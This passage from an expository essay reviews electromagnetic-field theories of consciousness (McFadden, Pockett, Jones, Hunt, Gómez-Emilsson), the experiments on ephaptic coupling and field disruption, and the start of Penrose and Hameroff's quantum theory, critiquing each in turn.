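4. The neuron now has a negative region near one end and a positive region near the other. Physicists call such a pair a dipole.

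One neuron's dipole is probably too weak to measure from outside the cell. But pyramidal neurons stand side by side and point towards the surface, so when thousands of them receive signals at the same moment, their dipoles add up. If the signals arrive at different times, the dipoles mostly cancel. They also cancel in stellate cells, whose dendrites point in all directions. An electrode in the tissue records the sum as a local field potential, and electrodes on the scalp record a blurred version, the EEG. According to *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness*, these recordings come mainly from currents at synapses and less directly from the spikes that neurons send along their fibres. The field therefore reflects the signals neurons receive more than those they send.

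### The argument from binding

We see a red square as one thing, although the visual system processes its colour and shape along separate pathways. In *Neuroelectrical Approaches To Binding Problems*, Jones (2016) cites the neuroscientist Semir Zeki's findings that these pathways lack systematic connections with each other and that no single area of the cortex receives signals from all the others. Jones argues that if neural connections do not bring colour and shape together, the brain's electromagnetic field might, because it reaches across both pathways.

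In *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (cemi) Field Theory*, the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden argues that all the information in the brain's electromagnetic field is present at once in a single physical thing. The outputs of neurons and conventional computers, by contrast, depend on earlier signals that are no longer there. He compares those outputs to a university's offer letter, which depends on an applicant's exam results and references but does not contain them.

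McFadden also appeals to experiments by the neurobiologist Wolf Singer, who showed monkeys barely visible stimuli. The responding neurons fired at the same rate whether or not the monkeys noticed a stimulus, but they fired in synchrony only when the monkeys noticed it. Synchrony strengthens the field, so McFadden infers that awareness correlates with the field and not with firing itself. But synchronised spikes also reach the next neuron together, making it more likely to fire, and this can explain the result equally well without the field. Synchrony can also occur without consciousness, as it does in some epileptic seizures. In *Carving Nature at its Joints* (2023), McFadden replies that the field in such a seizure is strong but too regular to carry any information.

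Jones adds that neurons are separate and grainy, whereas a patch of colour looks smooth, as a strong field is. Place's warning about the phenomenological fallacy applies here, because an experience of something smooth need not itself be smooth. Jones would reject this reply because he thinks visual images literally exist in the field, but the smooth look of a colour gives people who don't share that view no reason to adopt it.

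### From Köhler's currents to conscious information

The idea began with the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who proposed from 1920 onwards that seeing a shape involves a field in the cortex with a corresponding form. In the 1950s Karl Lashley and Roger Sperry tried to disrupt the currents Köhler had proposed, but the animals they tested could still carry out visual tasks. Pockett considers Köhler's theory disproved, while Jones thinks the animals may have solved the tasks using other abilities. Pockett also points out that Köhler's currents were hypothetical, whereas neuroscientists routinely measure local field potentials.

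Pockett's view is an identity theory like Place's, except that she identifies experiences with spatial patterns in the field rather than with the activity of neurons. Some of her evidence comes from Walter Freeman, who found that different smells went with different electrical patterns across the smell areas of animals' brains. The patterns changed after the animals learned to associate a smell with a reward, so they did not depend only on the chemical in the air.

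At first Pockett thought conscious fields caused behaviour by making neurons fire, but in 2002 she objected that the fields are too local to reach the neurons that control movement. She then concluded that consciousness does not initiate actions, and used this to work out which fields are conscious. The cortical areas that initiate movement are unusual in lacking layer 4, which contains mostly stellate cells and so should be electrically almost neutral. Pockett therefore proposed that every conscious field has a negative layer at the surface and two positive layers below it, separated by a neutral layer.

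In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of awake patients during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, which has a layer 4, made patients feel that they wanted to move. Stimulating the premotor cortex made them move, but they denied having moved. These results fit Pockett's proposal, but they also fit any other theory that locates experience outside the premotor cortex. When she wrote, nobody had recorded all the layers at once in an awake mammal to check for the pattern she proposed. Her theory gives consciousness no direct influence on behaviour, so the causal argument for physicalism, which assumes that pain makes a person pull her hand away, does not support her version of the identity theory.

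McFadden, by contrast, thinks the conscious field does influence behaviour. Small changes in the field can determine whether a neuron on the verge of firing does so, and he believes this is how we carry out voluntary actions. (The next section discusses the laboratory evidence.) He identifies consciousness with the information in the field, not with its physical pattern. He thinks we can chew gum while cycling because automatic tasks run along separate neurons, but cannot read a book while chatting because conscious tasks must share one field. His theory implies that conventional computers, which engineers design to prevent interference between fields, can never be conscious.

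McFadden also claims to explain why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience. The cerebellum is so tightly folded that currents in neighbouring patches run in opposite directions and their fields cancel. This explains why scalp electrodes barely detect it, but the cancellation is nearly complete only at a distance. A field remains close to each patch, and McFadden would need another reason to deny that this field is conscious.

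Jones holds that the energy of the field is conscious, rather than a pattern or information. Physicists describe a field by its effects on charges, which leaves open what the field is in itself, and Jones proposes that it is experience. He thinks all matter has minimal experiences, which strong fields unite into a mind. Hunt and Schooler also start from panpsychism, but they think resonance, in which things vibrate at a shared frequency, unites these experiences.

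Field theorists agree that some part of the brain's electromagnetic field is conscious, but disagree about which part. For example, Pockett's theory requires layers, which rules out the thalamus, where Ward and Guevara locate the conscious field.

### A field without an edge

The field of a single charge weakens with the square of the distance, so it is a hundred times weaker at ten times the distance. A dipole's field weakens faster because the fields of its positive and negative charges nearly cancel far away. If the charges are a distance d apart, the field at a distance r from their midpoint, along the line through them, is proportional to 1/(r − d/2)² − 1/(r + d/2)². When r is much larger than d, this is close to 2d/r³, so the field is about a thousand times weaker at ten times the distance.

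The field of a tiny dipole weakens with the cube of distance but never reaches zero. If its strength is 1 at a millimetre, it is a thousandth at a centimetre, a millionth at ten centimetres and a billionth at a metre. The cube rule applies only when the distance is large compared with the source, so the field near a synchronised patch of cortex several centimetres wide weakens more slowly.

Pockett uses the cube law to explain why minds are private. She argues that the conscious patterns exist only within a few millimetres of the neurons that generate them, so nobody else can share them. The field extends further than that, but she could reply that its fine detail is lost first and that nothing like the original pattern reaches another head.

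But the same explanation would divide a single brain. When two people rest their heads together, the nearest parts of their brains are about three centimetres apart, while the hearing areas on the two sides of one person's brain are about ten centimetres apart. By the cube law, the field of a small source at the edge of one brain would be more than 30 times stronger at the nearest part of the other person's brain than ten centimetres away in its own. The skull conducts poorly and would reduce the difference, but it would be strange if only a layer of bone kept the two people from being one subject.

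A field theorist could say that distant parts of one brain share an experience because the neurons connecting them synchronize their activity. That is plausible, but it means that the connections between neurons determine which regions belong to one mind, even though the field was supposed to explain a unity that those connections could not.

### Shields, thresholds and strong fields

In 2006 McFadden suggested that the fluid around the brain acts as a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks outside electric fields. According to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, the fluid's high conductivity is supposed to keep such fields from normally influencing the brain's own. This would help explain why people do not lose their train of thought when they walk under a power line. It would also keep people's fields from merging into a crowd's field, which offers an answer to Gómez-Emilsson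 and Percy's private boundary problem and, as far as fields are concerned, to the higher-levels problem.

But magnetic fields pass through the fluid; otherwise, magnetoencephalography and magnetic stimulation of the cortex would not work. The shield is also only an accident of anatomy. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that if someone could safely remove the fluid, or connect two brains' fields in some other way, McFadden's theory would lead us to expect the two people to merge. He could accept this. But a shield around the whole brain does not explain why there are no smaller subjects inside it, so the lower-levels problem remains. The shield does not solve the temporal problem either.

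In 2020 McFadden wrote that a conscious field must have "sufficient complexity". This requirement deals with part of the lower-levels problem by excluding the fields of single cells. But he does not say how much complexity is sufficient, so Rosenberg's objection to thresholds applies. The requirement also does not determine where a subject's boundary lies. If the field of a whole brain is complex enough, so is the field of the same brain minus a cubic millimetre, so the requirement still allows Unger's billions of overlapping subjects.

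McFadden offers another, more promising criterion when he defines consciousness as the part of the field's information that is "downloaded to motor neurons" (quoted in Jones and Hunt, 2023, *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*). This gives each body its own mind, because one person's field does not move another person's arm. But a field influences neurons to varying degrees, so the criterion sets no sharp boundary. It also does not determine whether several regions of the field that affect movement make up one subject or several.

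Jones accepts that there is only one electromagnetic field in the universe, but thinks it is fully conscious only where it is strongest, along the currents in active circuits. The field between two people's heads is too weak to unite their minds, which answers the private boundary problem and most of the higher-levels problem. But field strength varies gradually, so there is no hard boundary. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also object that a brain contains many regions with a strong field, which leaves open why a person seems to have only one of the resulting experiences, and which one.

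Jones answers that strong fields run continuously along connected circuits. For example, he thinks the fibres of the corpus callosum join the two hemispheres' maps of the visual field into one image. Cutting the corpus callosum should therefore divide visual experience, which agrees with the classical findings about split-brain patients. But this also makes the theory hard to distinguish from one in which the circuits themselves are conscious, because both give the mind the same boundary.

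### The slowest shared rhythm

Hunt and Schooler (2019), in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, propose that vibrating things combine into a larger subject when they resonate together. Their general resonance theory applies to all matter, but they think electromagnetic fields are the most important at the scale of living things. In this theory, a mind extends as far as its parts can exchange signals within one cycle of the slowest rhythm they share. If signals travel at five metres a second, the limit is 12.5 centimetres for a shared rhythm of 40 cycles a second and half a metre for a rhythm of ten cycles a second.

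Unlike a complexity threshold, this rule would let researchers calculate the size of a conscious subject, but the result depends on which signals they choose. Electromagnetic disturbances travel so much faster than nerve impulses that the same rhythm would allow a subject far larger than a person. Jones and Hunt say the boundary has to be worked out separately for each pathway, so a person's mind may have different limits for nerve impulses and for fields. They do not explain why these limits should form a single boundary.

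The theory answers the lower-levels problem by accepting that smaller subjects exist. Nautilus' *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Has an Easy Part We Can Solve* quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead: "The many become one and are increased by one". A person's dominant consciousness would contain many smaller ones that persist. Integrated information theory forbids this. Hunt suggested in 2020 that larger subjects might also exist, and others have used the theory to explain group consciousness. A choir that sings in time could therefore be a subject. The theory still has to explain why people's experience stays so consistently at the scale of a person. As for the temporal problem, Jones and Hunt expect a mind's boundaries to shift slightly all the time, as its rhythms do.

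Resonance does not set a sharp boundary, because two rhythms can be almost in step. Hunt and Schooler reply that shared resonance can cause a phase transition, a sudden change like water freezing, in the speed and amount of information exchanged. A phase transition would give a sharp boundary, but researchers would still have to find one in the brain and show that it occurs around the right region.

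Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also object that exact synchrony depends on the observer's motion. According to special relativity, people in relative motion disagree about which events in different places are simultaneous, so two rhythms exactly in step for one observer are not for another. This matters only if synchrony must be perfect. For events ten centimetres apart, someone walking past and someone standing still would disagree by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, while a fast brain rhythm takes several thousandths of a second to complete a cycle. They accept that a rule with some tolerance avoids the difficulty, though the amount of tolerance would then need a justification.

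### Closed pockets in the field

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's own solution relies on topology, the study of features that survive stretching and bending. A soft clay doughnut, for example, keeps its hole when squeezed, unless the clay tears or the hole is pressed shut. Whether a loop is closed is another such feature. Although fields weaken gradually, a line in a field either joins up with itself or does not. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that if lines close up in the right way, they can temporarily seal off a pocket, much as a twist in a long balloon separates one bubble from the rest. They identify each subject with one such pocket.

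A pocket has an extent in time as well as in space. In their example it is several centimetres across and lasts a few thousandths of a second. They use it to answer each of the five problems:

- Hard boundary: a pocket is either closed or not, and observers in relative motion agree about which.
- Lower and higher levels: every pocket is a subject, but most are brief and very simple. A person's experience belongs to the pocket that encloses activity from the brain's short-term memory.
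- Private boundary: two people's pockets could merge in principle, but bringing the necessary parts of their brains close enough would probably destroy both pockets. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think twins with joined brains more likely exchange information between separate subjects.
- Temporal boundary: each pocket lasts only a moment, and the next one draws on the same memories, which produces the sense of a continuing self.

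Rosenberg called the idea of subjects at every level "panpsychism run wild". Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that a body already contains some 30 trillion cells and that large numbers are no reason to deny that something exists. This is a fair reply to the complaint about numbers, but it is harder to explain why only one pocket should contain a person's memories. They say that any electromagnetic activity can be inside only one closed pocket at a time. But one closed surface can lie inside another, like a small balloon inside a larger one, and they allow that smaller subjects may exist within us. If two nested pockets both enclosed the memory activity, a person would contain two subjects with the same memories. To prevent this, they would need an extra rule, like the exclusion rule in integrated information theory.

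Closed lines are also unlikely to seal anything off. Magnetic field lines nearly always form closed loops. Around a straight cable, for example, they are circles. No line crosses from one circle to the next, yet a compass outside a circle still responds when the current inside it changes. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy support their claim with physicists' work on knotted light, but those knots are mathematical solutions for empty space or patterns in laboratory beams. The slowly changing fields in a brain's salty tissue are very different, and nobody has shown that they contain sealed pockets.

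By May 2026 Gómez-Emilsson had published a longer defence, *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, written with much help from the AI model Claude. He rejects one simple definition of a pocket, as the region inside the surface where some quantity equals zero, because adding the same amount to that quantity everywhere would move the surface even if it made no physical difference. He proposes to use features that do not depend on the choice of zero, such as the number of times a field's direction turns as one goes around a point. For a vortex that number is an integer, so it cannot fall gradually to zero.

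He also argues that pockets avoid the problem Bostrom raised with his insulated wires. A sheet of insulation can divide a computer into two working copies, but pushing a barrier through a vortex does not produce two copies of the vortex. If subjects are pockets, there is always a definite number of them. This is an advantage over theories that identify consciousness with computation, if the pockets exist.

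Gómez-Emilsson and Percy planned to test the proposal in three stages. Researchers would first build a detailed model of the electromagnetic activity in the relevant part of the brain, then search it for closed structures. Finally, if they could do so safely, they would disrupt one of these structures with targeted electromagnetic pulses. If the theory is right, the person's whole experience should briefly collapse and then return, instead of changing only in content. The size of the structures would also help decide between field theories, because Jones would expect small ones along ion channels and McFadden would expect them to span the brain.

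The third stage would need careful controls, because a magnetic pulse also makes neurons fire, which might itself cause a brief loss of consciousness. Gómez-Emilsson accepts that the pulses would have to change experience in ways that synchrony and the flow of information do not predict. He adds that researchers would first have to identify the right field quantities, find stable structures of the right size in brains, and show that these change along with the unity of experience. He writes that "None of this is in hand" and describes his argument as a constraint on what an answer could look like, not an empirical theory.

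### Whether continuity is enough for unity

All these theories assume that a continuous field is a good candidate for a unified experience. But the air in a concert hall is continuous too, and nobody infers that it is conscious. There is also only one electromagnetic field, so if continuity were enough to produce a unified mind, the whole universe would have a single mind. Defenders of universal fields accept something close to this conclusion, but theories based on the brain's field are meant to explain how each person has a separate mind.

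McFadden replies that an electromagnetic field is a single thing in a stronger sense than air is. He says it has the same unity as a single photon, the smallest unit of light, and combines information physically. A compass needle, for example, responds at once to the combined pull of the whole Earth. But the needle registers only the total, and many arrangements of magnets could turn it in the same direction, so it does not contain information about each magnet. Similarly, the brain's electric field has only one strength and direction at any point, and the information about a red square and the smell of coffee is spread over many points, just as it is spread over many neurons.

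Jones and Hunt, who themselves favour field theories, raise a related difficulty. A visual image has the right colour in the right place, but a field spreads through all the visual circuits and seems to pool their information indiscriminately. Synapses could in theory connect a particular colour to a particular shape, but a field has no such selective links. Jones proposes that the image has the spatial layout of the retina or of the brain's visual maps, with a strong local field at each point. This again relies on the arrangement of the neurons to explain where the colours go.

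Jones replies more directly to the general objection. He holds that consciousness is what the field is in itself, so the continuity of the field is the continuity of the experience, and there is no gap between the two to explain. This is consistent, but it assumes the identity that the binding argument was meant to support. Jones adds that continuity and unity deteriorate together as a field weakens, since he ties continuity to energy that stays high across space. But in classical physics a weak field is as continuous as a strong one, so his reply depends on the field's strength as well as on continuity in the ordinary sense.

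Gómez-Emilsson takes the objection further. Even inside a closed pocket, what happens at each point depends only on the points immediately around it, so a pocket might be no more unified than a row of falling dominoes. He considers whether a whole experience could be concentrated at a single point, but rejects this because it would take far higher frequencies than the brain produces. He proposes instead that a pocket lasts for perhaps tens of milliseconds, long enough for signals to cross it, and that its separate instants are only our way of dividing up a single object. But neurons in different parts of the cortex can also exchange signals within that time. If a unified experience needs only a closed system whose parts have had time to affect one another, a network of neurons might qualify as well, and the field would lose the advantage that first attracted theorists to it.

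## Experiments on whether the brain's electric fields influence neurons

McFadden's theory requires the brain's electric field to influence neurons' firing, which experiments can test. The earliest experiments tested Köhler's bolder idea that animals see shapes through electric currents in the cortex.

### Gold, tantalum and mica in the visual cortex

Köhler thought these currents spread through the tissue as they would through salt water, without keeping to nerve fibres. With Hans Wallach he found that after people stared at a figure for a while, other figures shown nearby looked displaced or distorted. He had expected this because a current can raise the resistance of the tissue it passes through, which would divert the next current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Wolfgang Köhler* (2002), he and Richard Held looked for the currents directly in 1949 by placing electrodes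 over the back of people's heads, and found that a current changed direction in time with an object moving back and forth. But he never proved that people see shapes by means of such currents.

If electric currents in the cortex shape perception, as Köhler proposed, metal in the visual cortex should divert them and distort what an animal sees. In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes put strips of gold foil and gold pins into the visual cortex of monkeys, and the monkeys' vision did not suffer. The researchers concluded that the currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration" (quoted in Hunt and MacIver, 2026, *A historical review of ephaptic field research*).

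In 1957 Sperry, who later tested split-brain patients, described experiments in which his group filled the visual cortex of cats with pieces of tantalum wire and left them there for months. The cats recognised patterns as well as they had before the operation, including difficult ones they had already learned. In another series, the researchers tried to block the currents with insulating mica plates. Some of these cats saw less well, but after comparing them with control animals, the researchers attributed the loss to tissue damage and not to the insulation.

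In a third series, the group made criss-cross cuts in the visual cortex, placing them as close together as possible in one cat. Four weeks later this cat performed only one or two steps below its old level, and after several months it could still tell a triangle from similar shapes. Sperry concluded that seeing patterns does not depend on nerve signals spreading far sideways within the cortex. This is a problem for some theories based on neurons, but not for Köhler's, because a current can pass through the fluid in a cut.

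Köhler disputed the tests of his theory. Stadler (1981) wrote in *Feldtheorie heute* that the tests were still extremely controversial, although the theory had largely disappeared from the international literature after them. One weakness of the tests is that metal in a salty fluid conducts weak, steady currents poorly, because ions collect at its surface until little more current flows. Tantalum also grows an insulating layer of oxide. The pins and wires may therefore have done little to the steady currents they were meant to short-circuit. The mica does not have this problem, but the damage it caused makes the result harder to interpret.

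*Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions* (MacIver, 2022) offers a different defence of field theories. Because the skull resists current, MacIver expects currents to extend further into the brain than out of it, and he suggests that the mind belongs to the overlapping fields near the brain's centre. Foil on the surface would hardly affect those fields. He may be right about the foil, but the pins and wires went into the cortex, and the animals were tested on seeing patterns, which depends on the area where the experimenters had inserted them.

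These experiments count against Köhler's claim that seeing shapes depends mainly on large currents, though less decisively than Lashley thought. They provide little evidence about whether fields have a small influence on when neurons fire, since an animal could lose that influence and still recognise a triangle.

### Neurons that respond without synapses

Ephaptic coupling is the influence of a field on a neuron without a synapse or any other direct connection. Angelique Arvanitaki introduced the terminology in 1942, when she found that activity in one nerve fibre could affect another lying against it. Most neuroscientists have since ignored the effect in the brain. The usual reason, which Shifman and Lewis (2019) give in *ELFENN*, is that the fields are weak wherever the fluid between cells conducts well.

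An electric field pushes ions towards one end of a neuron, which slightly raises the membrane voltage at one end and lowers it at the other. A field of one volt per metre typically shifts the voltage at a pyramidal neuron's cell body by about 0.1 to 0.3 millivolts. A resting neuron needs a shift of roughly 15 millivolts to fire. A weak field therefore cannot make a resting neuron fire, but it can hasten or delay firing in a neuron that is already about to fire.

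In 2010 Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick tested whether electric fields influence neurons in slices of ferret cortex, which produce slow waves of activity like those of deep sleep. When they applied slowly varying fields, the waves synchronised with them. Ruffini, Salvador and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, report that the weakest effective field was 0.5 volts per metre. Fields copied from recordings of the slices also synchronised the waves. In another test, a computer calculated a field from the slice's activity and applied it immediately. The rhythm became more regular when this field reinforced the slice's own field and less regular when it opposed the slice's field.

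In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues used twelve electrodes to study how electric fields affect individual neurons in slices of rat cortex. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* reports that the fields changed the membrane voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts. But neurons that were already firing tended to fire in time with the field, especially if it varied fewer than eight times a second. Such a small change can have this effect because the field reaches many neurons at once, and at any moment a few of them are close to firing.

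Brain slices have less background activity than a working brain. In a waking animal, thousands of synapses keep the voltage of a cortical neuron moving by several millivolts, so a half-millivolt push is much smaller relative to the background than it is in a slice.

### Waves that cross a cut

In 2019 Dominique Durand's laboratory cut a slice of mouse hippocampus in two and found that a slow wave of activity could still pass between the pieces, which synapses could not have carried. The effect mostly disappeared once the pieces were 0.4 millimetres apart. The group could also block such waves with an applied field about as strong as the tissue's own. In Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain's Electric Fields*, Tam Hunt writes that the reviewers found the result so unusual that they made the group replicate it twice.

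*Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (2021) extended the finding to the cortex. Slow waves in one piece of tissue altered the rhythm of a neighbouring piece with no synaptic connection to it, but only if the layers of the two pieces lined up. We would expect this if each piece acts as a dipole.

Hunt thinks the effect may be far more important than these experiments show. He cites an estimate that fields travel through grey matter about 5,000 times faster than neural firing, cubes that number, and obtains an information density up to 125 billion times higher, though he calls this only a potential. The calculation is wrong because a signal's speed does not determine how much information it carries. A field spreads almost instantly, but it changes only as fast as the currents that produce it, which are the same neural currents that carry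 the ordinary signals.

Callosotomy offers a test on a larger scale. The operation leaves the main visual areas of the two hemispheres facing each other across the midline, with their electric fields still overlapping. Yet the patients in Pinto's 2017 study could not compare a shape seen on one side with a shape seen on the other, so whatever passes between the hemispheres through their fields was not enough for this comparison. The result counts against Hunt and MacIver's suggestion that a brain-wide field binds distributed activity into one mind, unless they add, as Jones does, that the field must be strong along connected fibres.

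Fields in the slices influenced neurons over a fraction of a millimetre, so ephaptic coupling gives no reason to expect two people's minds to merge when their heads touch. But it also doesn't explain why a single brain has one mind, because a wave that crosses the cortex through fields must pass from each patch to the next, much as a signal passes through a chain of synapses.

### Fields in animals that are remembering

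Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller used recordings from monkeys that had to remember the position of a dot and then look towards it. In 2022 they reported that the neurons holding a given memory varied from trial to trial, while the electric field they calculated from the recordings was more stable and contained information about the remembered position. In 2023 they reported that information in the field helped predict later neural activity, which they took as evidence of ephaptic coupling in a living brain.

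This work does not demonstrate a causal role for fields, although Hunt and MacIver say it does, because Pinotsis and Miller did not change the field. Pinotsis and Miller estimated it from the activity of the same tissue, and an average over many neurons will usually be steadier than its components. A football crowd's total noise is steadier than any one supporter's voice, but this does not show that the noise controls the supporters. The statistics are consistent with the field either guiding the neurons or only reflecting their combined activity.

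More direct evidence came in 2024, when Soo Yeun Lee, Anastassiou and colleagues applied electric fields to single neurons from rodent and human cortex. Pyramidal neurons followed both slow and fast fields, whereas two classes of inhibitory neuron mainly followed fast ones. The effect therefore extends to fast rhythms, although the 2011 experiment might have suggested it was limited to slow ones, and fields could influence some types of cell more than others.

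*Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* (2025) measured the electrical disturbance a spike creates when it reaches the end of a nerve fibre and stops, and modelled its effect on neighbouring cells. Its best example is in the cerebellum, where the ending of one type of cell wraps around the part of a Purkinje cell that generates spikes. This confines the current and strengthens its effect. In the model, the arriving spike inhibits the Purkinje cell almost at once and may slightly excite it half a millisecond later.

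This clear example of a field influencing neurons' firing is awkward for field theories of consciousness because it comes from the cerebellum, which seems to contribute nothing to a person's experience. If such influence were a sign that a field is conscious, the cerebellum's field would be a strong candidate.

*Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (2026) simulates two neurons whose spike-starting regions are a thousandth of a millimetre apart, and tests whether a spike in one could trigger a spike in the other. It runs the simulation with the surrounding fluid at its normal conductivity, and then with that conductivity divided by 10, 20 and 50. It attributes triggering to abnormally high resistance, which agrees with the usual reason for ignoring fields. *The goo that binds us* (2026) gives fields a larger role. It cites models in which fields of 1 to 5 volts per metre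 shift the timing of spikes by one to three milliseconds, and argues that these small shifts accumulate across a population. The two papers are compatible, since a field that cannot make a neuron fire can still change when it fires.

### Brain scanners and other outside fields

A field theory has to explain why people stay conscious, and feel much the same, in an MRI scanner. The Cogitate volunteers, for example, recognised faces and letters inside one. The magnet in a typical hospital scanner has a strength of 3 tesla, while the brain's own magnetic field, outside the head, is roughly a ten-trillionth of a tesla. The objection is that if consciousness were an electromagnetic field, the scanner should overwhelm it.

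The brain's signalling depends on electric fields. The table compares their strengths in volts per metre. The ranges for the brain and for weak transcranial stimulation, in which electrodes pass a small current through the scalp, come from *The goo that binds us* and Hunt and MacIver. The other values are typical.

| Source | Electric field in the brain (volts per metre) | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
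| The brain itself | 1 to 10 | Mostly under 100 cycles a second |
| Weak transcranial stimulation | 0.4 to 0.8 | Steady, or at frequencies similar to the brain's |
| Magnetic stimulation pulse | About 100 | Lasts less than a thousandth of a second |
| MRI scanner: main magnet | None while the head is still | Constant |
| MRI scanner: switching coils | Up to a few | About 1,000 cycles a second |

The usual reply to the objection is that a static magnetic field is not the relevant variable, because it barely disturbs the brain's currents. It pushes only on moving charges, and ions in the brain drift very slowly. In an electric field E, an ion drifts at a speed of about u × E, where u, its mobility, is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ m²/(V·s) for sodium. The sideways push from a magnetic field of strength B is proportional to that speed times B, so its size relative to the electric push is u × B. At 3 tesla,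 this is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or less than a millionth. Fields also add together, so the brain's changing field is still present, with a constant field added to it.

This is a good reply for McFadden, who identifies consciousness with information in the field, and for Pockett, who identifies it with a spatial pattern. It works less well for Jones, who thinks the field's energy is conscious. The energy in each cubic metre of a magnetic field is B² ÷ 2μ₀, where B is the field's strength and μ₀ is a constant. At 3 tesla, this is about 3.6 million joules, whereas even the intense electric field across a cell membrane holds only around a thousand joules per cubic metre. Jones would have to explain why the magnet's energy does not count as conscious. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy have a similar difficulty if their closed pockets consist of magnetic field lines, because the magnet is so much stronger than the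 brain's field that the combined lines would run almost straight through the head and open every pocket.

MacIver argues that scanners support his view because their strong magnets make some people dizzy. But the dizziness has an ordinary explanation in the inner ear. According to calculations in the study he cites, the magnet acts on currents in the ear's fluid, which then presses on the organ that senses turning.

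The switching coils are a harder problem than the magnet because they produce electric fields about as strong as the brain's own. Neurons hardly respond to these fields, because their membranes take about ten milliseconds to charge and the field reverses long before that. But if the brain's field itself is conscious, adding another field of similar strength should change the experience anyway. A theorist could say that only slow changes matter, or that the coils' field is too smooth across the head to disturb the fine pattern of the brain's field.

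Either answer would be reasonable, but both would commit the theorist to predictions about weak transcranial stimulation, which can use the brain's own frequencies. Ruffini and colleagues modelled 401 people's heads and found that such stimulation produces fields of the same magnitude as the brain's. People who receive it mostly notice tingling on the scalp, and sometimes flickers of light that probably come from the retina. The theorist needs to say what else people should notice, and at what strength of stimulation.

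A magnetic pulse over the visual cortex can make a person see a flash. But the pulse also makes neurons fire, so every brain-based theory of consciousness predicts the flash.

### What would show that the field is the conscious thing

The experiments bear on three claims, and supporters of field theories often treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

- The brain has electric fields. Nobody disputes this, and hospitals record them every day.
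- These fields affect when neurons fire. Slice experiments have established this, but in a working brain the evidence is mostly indirect and the size of the effect is unknown.
- The field is what has the experience. None of these experiments tests this.

The effect of fields on firing does not show that fields are conscious. Brain temperature also affects firing, and nobody identifies experience with temperature. The effect still matters to field theorists, because without it a conscious field could not affect behaviour.

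To distinguish a field that is conscious from one that merely affects firing, researchers would have to vary the field and the firing separately and see which one experience follows. They could try this with monkeys trained to report what they see:

1. Record the firing and the field in part of the visual cortex while the animal reports a picture.
2. Change the field with electrodes while using light to control genetically modified neurons, so that they fire as they did before.
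3. Change the firing, and use the electrodes to keep the field as it was.
4. Compare the reports. If they follow the field in both conditions, that is evidence for the field theory. If they follow the firing, that is evidence against it.

Lashley and Sperry came closest to the second step because they tried to alter currents while leaving the neurons alone. A modern version of their experiments could also map the field before and after the intervention to measure how much it changed.

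The experiment faces two difficulties. Evidence for ephaptic coupling makes it harder to carry out, because if fields affect firing, researchers cannot easily change the field without also changing the firing. The second difficulty is more fundamental. A report results from neurons firing, so if every neuron in the brain fired as before, the animal would give the same report even if its experience had changed. Researchers can therefore hold firing constant only in one area and must let it vary elsewhere. A supporter of a brain-based view could then say that the experience belongs to the neurons whose firing changed, and that the field was only one of the causes.

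McFadden's theory is easier to refute than to confirm. If the conscious field guides voluntary action, cancelling its changes should disrupt deliberate movements more than automatic ones. If deliberate movements continued normally, that would be strong evidence against his theory. If they were disrupted, this would show that fields help to control behaviour, but supporters of a brain-based view could accept that too.

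## Quantum theories of consciousness and their tests

Gómez-Emilsson saw a problem with fields, which is that what happens at each point depends only on the points around it, so a field may be no more unified than a row of falling dominoes. Some theorists think everything in classical physics has this problem and conclude that a unified mind needs a quantum state.

### Superposition, collapse and entanglement

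A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. The two alternatives interfere as waves do, so the particle is not just in one place that we don't know. But anyone who measures its position finds it in one place, and the textbook rule is that the superposition has collapsed at random into that state. Two particles are entangled if their joint state cannot be split into a separate state for each.

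Physicists disagree about whether collapse is a real event. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks it is real and involves gravity. Mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two places would put space and time into a superposition of two curvatures. Penrose argues that this is unstable, and that the superposition should collapse by itself after a time of about t = ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Heavier objects have a larger E, so they collapse sooner. Lajos Diósi reached the same formula independently.

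### Orchestrated objective reduction

In the mid-1990s Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff developed a theory of consciousness based on quantum collapse, called orchestrated objective reduction. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) reviews and defends it. Penrose already believed that human mathematical understanding could not be a computation, and he hoped that collapse might supply the non-computational element. Hameroff suggested that the collapse might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 billionths of a metre wide that act as scaffolding inside cells. In the theory, the tubulin proteins that make up the microtubules of many neurons enter one shared superposition, and when it collapses, the person has a moment of experience. Some physicists had suggested that consciousness causes collapse, but Penrose proposed instead that collapse produces conscious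 experience.

The formula shows how much protein a moment of experience would need:

1. Hameroff and Penrose originally set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second that often accompanies conscious perception. Dividing ħ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) by 0.025 seconds gives an E of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.
2. They assume that each atomic nucleus in the protein is displaced by about the radius of a carbon nucleus, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. The self-energy for one carbon nucleus is roughly Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass and a the radius. This is about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules.
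3. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon atoms, so it contributes about 10⁻⁴³ joules.
4. Dividing the total by this contribution gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins.

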